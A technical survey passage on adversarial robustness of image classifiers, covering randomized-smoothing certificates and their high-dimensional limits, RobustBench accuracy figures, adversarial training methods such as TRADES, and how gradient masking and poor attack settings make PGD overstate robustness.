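Re-estimating the statistics recovered most of the loss. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network rose to 74.2% and 62.4% at the two noise levels, and the ImageNet network to 53.4% and 44.9%. Ordinary networks gained much less, so the adjustment alone cannot explain the recovery. Adversarial training had apparently produced weights that could work well on noisy images, but not with the saved statistics. The adjustment requires a supply of noisy images. At σ = 0.5, batches of eight gave 57.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 11.5% on ImageNet, compared with 44.8% on ImageNet with batches of 512.

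Nandy and colleagues then applied the smoothing procedure. They used σ = 0.25 for the network with its original statistics and σ = 0.5 for the others. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the network trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 and for one trained on noise:

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, original statistics | 36.0 | 29.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
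| Adversarially trained, re-estimated statistics | 53.7 | 42.9 | 22.7 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Trained on noise | 51.7 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing still certifies 29.4% of images at radius 0.5 with the original statistics, so it does not fail completely. (The zeros in that row follow from the sampling limit of 0.95.) On ImageNet it comes much closer to failing completely, certifying 4.0% of images at radius 0.5 with the original statistics and 39.4% with the new ones.

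The adjustment barely changed robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, which was 51.9% before and 52.2% after, but it raised accuracy under noise with σ = 0.25 by 34 percentage points. This is good evidence that the certificates were missing because the network handled noise poorly, not because it was vulnerable to small changes to the image. The comparison is not exact, because the adjusted network's statistics changed with each batch and the attack had to average over ten versions of the network, which may have weakened the attack.

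Certificates and robustness are still related, however. With re-estimated statistics and σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose with the adversarial training budget, from 0.36 at 4/255 to 0.52 at 8/255 and 0.60 at 16/255. These averages count images without a correct certificate as zero.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

Nandy and colleagues present their method as a way to certify adversarially trained networks. In a 2022 revision, they take the predicted label from the original network and the certified radius from the smoothed version of the adjusted network. But the certificate does not apply to the original network's predictions, as we can see by separating three classifiers:

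- f is the original network, with the statistics saved from training.
- f* has the same weights but re-estimated statistics.
- g* takes a majority vote over f*'s answers on noisy copies.

The theorem guarantees that g*(x + δ) = g*(x) for every δ shorter than R, but it places no restriction on f. If f and g* both classify an image as a cat, and the certified radius is 0.5, an attacker may still find a perturbation of length 0.3 that makes f classify the image as a dog. The certificate remains valid because g* still classifies the image as a cat, but anyone who relies on f gets the wrong label.

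Extending the guarantee to f would require a proof that f agrees with the smoothed classifier g* throughout the certified region. Since g* is constant there, this would mean proving that f is constant too, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish. The alternative is to use g* for the predictions as well, but this replaces the network that PGD tested with another classifier. Training or modifying a network so that smoothing works better also replaces the network that PGD tested.

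The base classifier must also stay the same when the attacker changes the image. Nandy and colleagues ensure this in their main experiments by freezing the new statistics before certification. If a system instead re-estimated the statistics from each incoming batch, an attacked image could change them and therefore change f*.

A similar problem affects a variant in which they choose a different σ for each image. It appears to perform very well, as they report 66.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 for the network trained at 8/255, without changing the statistics. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem compares g at x with g at x + δ under the same σ. If the attack can change which σ the method selects, the two predictions come from different smoothed classifiers, and the theorem does not cover the comparison.

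### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball around the image, but an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows any perturbation within a cube. The ball covers the whole cube only if its radius is at least ε√d, the distance to the corners (1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255).

With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.74 requires a pA of about 0.9997, so f can misclassify at most about one in 4,000 noisy copies. At this noise level, the adversarially trained network misclassifies most copies with its original statistics, and more than a third even with re-estimated ones. With σ = 0.25, the required pA is so close to 1 that proving it would take about four trillion samples per image, even if f never made a mistake.

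The certificates that Nandy and colleagues obtained shrink accordingly. With re-estimated statistics, the CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 45.8% at ℓ∞ 2/255, but only about 3% at 8/255, the budget it was trained for. The original network kept 51.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

On ImageNet, the corners of the 4/255 cube are about 6.1 away from the image. With 100,000 samples, certifying that distance would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range of a colour value. No image could get such a certificate at the noise levels Nandy and colleagues used.

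### Limits in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise cannot help much for ℓ∞ in high dimensions.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each pixel value. The argument uses a classifier whose output depends only on whether the sum of an image's values passes a threshold. If the image has d values and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noise partly cancels out and typically moves the sum by σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the sum by εd, because nothing cancels. The attacker can therefore match the effect of the noise with an ε of only σ/√d.

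A smoothing certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed probabilities, including this one, so the largest ℓ∞ radius it can cover is σ/√d times a factor that depends on pA and pB. More generally, the radius in an ℓp norm with p above 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian noise achieves this rate, and no distribution in a broad family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise improves on it by more than a constant factor when the dimension is high and pA is close to 1.

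*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) removed the assumption of independence. For a guarantee to hold with any base classifier, the noise distribution must be hard to tell apart from every allowed shift of it. The ℓ∞ cube contains at least d/2 long shifts at right angles to one another, and the noise has to spread out along all of them. Its variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values, which would obscure the content of large enough images. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is already close to the best smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

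This result describes how the required noise grows, but it is too loose to explain the failure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If we want the guarantee wherever the top class leads the runner-up by more than 0.5 in probability, Blum and colleagues' bound for CIFAR-10 gives a minimum noise level of only about 0.09 per pixel value, less than researchers normally use. They did not try to optimise the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher.

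Both results leave open the option of adding more noise, if the network can still classify the images. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a certificate based only on the labels f gives to noisy copies cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii on the order of 1/√d when d is large. The value of 1/√d is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for ImageNet, but the result holds only up to a constant factor.

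One reply is that larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution picture repeat much of the same information, so averaging them removes some of the noise. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without hurting accuracy, the certified ℓ∞ radius would not shrink. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they compared CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. Certificates grew with resolution because the networks classified noisy images more accurately. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, where the larger images come with a harder task, the ℓ2 radius hardly increased at the same noise level. The ℓ∞ radius therefore fell almost as fast as 1/√d, which drops by a factor of seven between the two datasets.

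For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, a known upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius stays roughly constant as the dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound, which contains the factor 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. However, the bound also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, which is about σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, leaving a bound of roughly 5σ. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' formula, in which d does not appear.

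The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found little work on getting around the limits themselves. It singled out two approaches: reducing the dimension of the images and sampling from a second noise distribution. The second approach aims to make certificates cover more by using more information about f.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a general argument that the limits come from the certificates and not from smoothing itself, because pA alone gives no information about the shape of the boundary. For the network that is right inside a ball of radius 14.2, the smoothed classifier keeps the right answer for perturbations up to a length of about 3.2, but the certificate stops at 0.5 because it has to allow for a flat boundary with the same pA.

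Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for signs of this problem in three CIFAR-10 networks trained on uniform noise. If the certificate is as large as it could be, the share of correct answers should fall when the noise spreads slightly further. That share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so their certificates were probably too small. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that testing f with enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. In the general case, though, the number of distributions their proof needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

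Even a perfect certificate of this kind would apply only to g. It would not help with the network that classifies correctly only within a distance of 1, because g already misclassifies the unperturbed image.

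## How much accuracy do adversarially trained networks keep under attack?

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the RobustBench tables of Croce and colleagues gets 93.68% of unaltered test images right, and 73.71% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network in the same table falls from 94.78% to 0.00%. Adversarially trained networks average about 53% under attack on CIFAR-10, and less on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Like all results from attacks, these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

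### The first results

Mądry and colleagues published the baseline results in 2017, for attacks on MNIST digits that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack with a single signed gradient step. A network adversarially trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 scored 98.8% on unaltered digits, 95.6% against the single-step attack, and 89.3% against the strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

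On CIFAR-10 the drop was much larger. An ordinary network scored 95.2% on unaltered images, and the adversarially trained one scored as follows with a budget of 8/255 and PGD steps of 2/255:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
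| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

The network had trained against seven-step attacks, and extending the attack to 20 steps caused errors on another 4.2% of images. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings hardly lowered the accuracy further. They called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

In the last two rows, the attacker cannot see the network's weights and has to compute the perturbations on a substitute. An ordinary network is a very poor substitute, since its adversarial examples lower the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. A separately trained robust copy works better, but accuracy is still 14 points higher than under a direct attack with the same number of steps.

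MNIST is an unusually easy case for this threat model. Most pixels in a digit are almost pure black or white, so after a change of 0.3 a black pixel is still darker than a white one. A network can undo much of the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy the picture as well as the perturbation. This is one reason to treat MNIST results as weak evidence about robustness on other datasets.

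Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification needs larger networks than ordinary classification. When they trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, although networks of that size could learn the task from unaltered images. A boundary that keeps a cube around each training image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

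### What raised the figures

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the training objective. It divides adversarial risk into two parts: the images a network gets wrong without any perturbation, and the images it gets right but could get wrong within the budget. The new objective has a term for each:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max { KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

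The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists differ. This term penalises the network when a perturbation changes its prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

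A TRADES network in the RobustBench table has 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.08% under attack. The second figure is about seven points higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured, even though RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes two kinds of PGD and is generally harder to withstand than PGD alone. The two networks also differ in design, so the TRADES training objective may not account for the whole gain.

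More training images raised the figures further. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% with the help of unlabelled images. The effect of data is easiest to see in WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers that are each 16 times as wide as in the standard design, because several teams trained it on different data:

| Training images | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
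| With extra real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With better generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the first three of these networks, and Wang and colleagues trained the fourth. The generated images came from diffusion models, which produce new pictures by gradually removing noise from random values. Some training details also changed from year to year, but the first two rows come from the same paper, where the extra images added almost nine points to accuracy under attack.

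Larger networks also keep more accuracy under attack, though size matters less than data in these comparisons. With the 2021 generated images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. The 18-layer network did slightly better than a far larger network trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images (57.14%).

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same ingredients on a different kind of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine with which. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a WideResNet and usually needs more data. Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and generated images, then measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

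| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The benefit is probably smaller than the first row suggests. Wu and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 epochs and did not stop early when performance on held-out images began to fall. A network trained that long on the same 50,000 real images can memorise them, which hurts its accuracy on new ones. Still, the network that saw no real images came within 0.21 points of the best mixture, so the generated images were clearly good enough to teach robustness.

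They then tried a larger network and longer training. Their smaller transformer kept 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. A larger one reached 72.17% in the same number of epochs, and the smaller one reached 72.52% when they tripled its training. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs gave 74.97% under attack and 95.76% on unaltered images. The 74.97% is 1.26 points above the best network on RobustBench, which does not list theirs.

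The best network that does appear there is WideResNet-94-16, which has the 73.71% quoted at the start of this section. It is the largest network in a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount of generated data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that the gains from scale level off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

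Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the right answer, but on a 32 × 32 pixel image a change of 8/255 can sometimes make a blurry cat look like a dog. If the ceiling is near 90%, a score of 73.71% is about 16 points below what is achievable, rather than 26. However, the ceiling is an extrapolation well beyond any existing network, and such images account for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

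### Where the field stands

The best scores are a poor guide to how a typical network performs. In VanillaBench, Bunzel averaged the results for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard. The last column below shows the highest score in the RobustBench tables as of May 2026.

| Threat model | Networks | Mean, unaltered | Mean, AutoAttack | Best, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
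| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 59.68% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy drops by an average of about 34 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 networks start with lower accuracy, so they lose a larger share of their correct answers, about 52% compared with 39% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of training images over ten times as many classes, so each network trains on far fewer examples of each class and has more wrong classes close to the correct one. The ImageNet average looks better than the CIFAR-100 average partly because its attack budget is half as large.

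These averages include networks from both 2018 and 2024, and both small experimental networks and very large ones. They summarise the published work as a whole, but someone choosing a network today would start from the last column.

Adversarial risk combines the errors a network makes without an attack and those the attack adds. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench table misclassifies 5.22% of images without an attack, and the attack causes errors on the other 94.78%. For the best adversarially trained network, the figures are 6.32% and 19.97%. Adversarial training has therefore removed almost four-fifths of the failures that the attack causes. The adversarially trained network still fails on 26 of every 100 images under attack, more than four times its error rate without an attacker.

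Small differences near the top of the tables mean little. The two best ImageNet networks score 59.68% and 59.56%. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so the gap between them is six images. Research teams have also compared their networks on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, which tends to favour designs that happen to suit those images.

### MeanSparse

VanillaBench gives first place on CIFAR-10 to another network, with 75.28% robust accuracy. It combines Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. MeanSparse requires no new adversarial training. It adds an operation to a finished network, acting on the features, which are the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its answer:

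1. Subtract the feature's average value.
2. If the remaining deviation is small, set it to zero.
3. Add the average back.

The idea is that small deviations from the average contribute little to correct classification but give an attacker many places to make small changes that add up. Removing these deviations should weaken the attack and barely affect accuracy on unaltered images.

Under AutoAttack it seemed to work on every dataset. But the RobustBench tables now have lower figures for the same networks:

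| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, RobustBench in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all four cases the gain is now a small loss, most likely because someone found a stronger attack. RobustBench aims to show the "best known robust accuracy" for each network, and its maintainers accept results from adaptive attacks when these give lower accuracy than AutoAttack. MeanSparse is also a plausible target for an adaptive attack because the operation it adds flattens a range of feature values. Small changes to a feature within that range don't affect the output, so the feature's gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information.

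With the new figures, Bartoldson and colleagues' original network has the best score in the table, and there is no longer evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust. The new figures do not show that it makes them less robust, though. If the stronger attack was specific to MeanSparse, networks without it may not have been tested as thoroughly, and their scores could fall too. The correction barely changes Bunzel's averages, because few of the networks included use MeanSparse.

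The same caution applies to newer methods of this type. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a module that can be added to existing designs improves an adversarially trained 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99%. It also reports gains under AutoAttack, as MeanSparse did at first. Its test networks are much smaller than the leaders on RobustBench, so the result does not change the best known score.

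### The cost on unaltered images

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Papers on robustness rarely say how many more, because they usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones. Bunzel therefore looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture for each robust network. Where no such figure existed, he used a related architecture. The average losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

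| Threat model | All matches | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The CIFAR-100 figure for all matches is almost certainly too high. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel's comparison implies that an ordinary network would score 95.34% on CIFAR-100. He uses the same figure for CIFAR-10, and it is far above the 80.75% he gives for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The loss of about 14 points among the ten networks with an exact match is the safer estimate.

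On CIFAR-10, a loss of 7.59 points raises the error rate on unaltered images from about 5% to 12.5%. Mądry and colleagues' first network lost almost the same amount, 7.9 points. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget used additional training data, and most of the ordinary networks they are matched with did not. The extra data probably raised accuracy on unaltered images, so adversarial training may have reduced those networks' accuracy by more than the table suggests.

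The best recent robust networks lose much less accuracy on unaltered images than the average robust network. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 93.68% on these images, about two points below the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer reaches 95.76%, almost matching the ordinary WideResNet. Both are several points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of robust networks on unaltered images rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, although newer architectures account for some of that improvement.

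Within a single architecture, accuracy under attack does not always rise as accuracy on unaltered images falls. In TRADES, raising β should make a network more robust and less accurate on unaltered images. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for their smaller transformer, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. But accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 71.22% to 71.31% at β = 3, then fell to 70.69% at β = 6, so raising β above 3 reduced both kinds of accuracy.

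Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, does this and has 83.08% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 41.80% under attack. The most robust single network in that table has 75.22% and 42.66%, so MixedNUTS gains almost eight points on unaltered images and loses less than one point under attack.

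Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on unattacked images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that attackers know the network's weights and that an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. With the CIFAR-10 averages, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.59 points on unattacked images and raises it by 53.44 points on attacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 12% of images are attacked. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, compared with an ordinary one that has 96.0% accuracy on unattacked images, the threshold is about 3%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than accidental ones, adversarial training is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

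## When does PGD report robustness that is not there?

PGD overstates a network's robustness when it misses adversarial examples that exist, either because the gradient does not lead to them or because the evaluator stops the search too soon. When the network causes the failure by making its gradients useless to the attack, researchers call it gradient masking. Several published defences that kept 50% to 75% accuracy under their designers' attacks kept 10% or less under better ones, and at least one of them used adversarial training. Networks trained against PGD in the ordinary way have usually lost only a few percentage points of accuracy under better attacks.

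### Networks without a usable gradient

The simplest way to defeat PGD is to give the network an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. If the network first rounds each pixel value, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But a change of 8/255 can still push many values to the next level and cause an error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and neither fell below the accuracy its designers had claimed.

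Each kind of unusable gradient needed its own workaround. For an operation like rounding, the attacker runs the network as usual but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the network makes random choices, such as how much to resize each image, a single gradient reflects only one set of choices, so the attacker averages the gradients from several runs. Other networks run a long optimisation before they answer, and the gradient can vanish or explode while passing back through the stages. The attacker can then search over a different set of variables that bypasses the optimisation.

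Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, appeared more robust than it was because its adversarial training relied on a weak attack. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary PGD cannot handle such inputs, so the designers trained and tested the network with a substitute attack and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 30%, using perturbations more harmful than any the network had been trained on. In the same study, the network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained without the encoding, kept 47%.

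Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern in other defences. The first two rows are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and the rest are for ImageNet with 2/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | about 47% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% |
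| Guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more typical before classifying it. This takes a long optimisation, and the gradient vanishes along the way. JPEG compression involves rounding, which also leaves no useful gradient. SPSA, the gradient-free attack, defeated both defences. The denoiser did have a usable gradient, but its original evaluators had computed their perturbations on the classifier alone. PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero.

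Adversarial training is the only defence in the table that a stronger attack did not break. SPSA found hardly any errors in the adversarially trained network that PGD had missed.

Defences that use randomness can also make an adversarially trained network look more robust than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, most of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers. One of them, Mixup Inference, blends each image with several randomly chosen ones and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it on an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending. With the blending, they reported about 57% under an adaptive attack that averaged the finished perturbations from several weak attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending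 itself, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so the defence had added almost no robustness.

### When the loss goes flat

PGD can also fail when every operation in the network is smooth. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by the same large positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier's answers stay the same. But it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the cross-entropy loss is almost flat.

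Suppose a classifier with two classes sees a picture of a cat, and the cat logit is 4 higher than the dog logit. Raising one pixel value by t reduces this lead by 50t, so the answer changes to "dog" once t passes 0.08. The attacker's budget is 0.10, so an adversarial example exists. If we multiply both logits by k, the slope of the loss is

slope = 50k · p(dog), where p(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(4 − 50t)))

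At the unaltered picture, where t = 0, this gives:

| k | Lead of the cat logit | p(dog) | Slope of the loss | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.90 | t = 0.08 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | t = 0.08 |
| 100 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷⁰, stored as 0 | t = 0.08 |

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last row the computer stores the slope as exactly zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its slope, and the sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts from the original picture never changes it. A random start rarely helps with a real image, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

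This has happened in published work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar case in a network that assigns a fixed target point to each class and picks the class whose point is closest to its output. Its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits lowered its accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. When they dropped cross-entropy and had the attack move the output towards the target points of the wrong classes, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

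A margin loss, which measures the correct class's lead over its closest rival, avoids the flat region. In the example its slope is 50k everywhere. It still depends on the scale of the logits, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble here too. They propose dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

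Here z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 4, 0 and −2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/6, or about −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged.

### Bad settings

Even when the gradients are good, an evaluator can choose settings that leave most of the errors undiscovered. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a group of CIFAR-10 networks trained to disagree with one another about the wrong classes. The budget was 0.01, and they made these changes one after another:

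| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of the boundary attack | 0% |

The original ten steps added up to ε, half the width of the allowed range, so a run that started on the wrong side could not reach the other. Fixing PGD's settings removed 41 of the 48 points. The boundary attack works in the opposite direction to PGD, starting from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong and following the edge of the misclassified region back towards the original image.

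Steps can also be too large, because the attack then jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss without reaching the top. Croce and Hein found that the loss typically levels off after a few steps, at a value that depends on the step size, so running the same attack for longer may achieve little. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε to explore the whole allowed set. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

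Auto-PGD and ordinary PGD were compared on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy under attack was 54.84% for PGD with its best fixed step size and 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Keeping the fixed steps but switching to a margin loss lowered accuracy to 50.42%. For these networks, changing the loss reduced accuracy about five times as much as adapting the step size.

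### Jagged loss surfaces

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point. If that slope changes direction within a distance much smaller than a PGD step, the gradient is a poor guide to whether the step will increase the loss.

k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defences, creates this problem on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss stays roughly level and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps even when they changed the image by less than 0.1%. The gradient on each level stretch contains no information about the next jump.

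The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training and the original evaluation both failed because they relied on an attack that could not find the errors.

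### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also distort the loss surface unintentionally. Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes only about twice the computation of ordinary training, but the resulting network may have no robustness to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network this way, it scored 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under the single-step attack and 0.0% under PGD. It did better under the single-step attack than on unaltered images, probably because it had learned to use the perturbations as clues to the right answer.

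In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) describe how accuracy under PGD can drop rapidly to about 0% while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

The single-step attack works well only if the loss rises roughly linearly from the image to the edge of the budget. It moves every pixel value by the full ε, so it always lands on a corner of the allowed cube. Training can lower the loss at that corner by making the network robust throughout the cube. But it can satisfy the training objective equally well by making the loss rise near the image and fall again before the corner.

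Suppose that the loss at a fraction t of the way from the image to the corner is 0.1 + 8t(1 − t). With two classes, the network misclassifies the input whenever the loss is above ln 2, about 0.69.

| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The gradient at the image accurately shows that the loss is rising, but the single-step attack follows it too far, all the way to t = 1, where the network classifies the input correctly. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget finds an error on its first step.

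The known remedies either make the training attack visit more of the cube or discourage the bending directly:

- Wong and colleagues (2020) start the single step from a random point in the cube and lengthen it to 1.25ε. De Palma and colleagues report that this prevents the collapse at moderate budgets.
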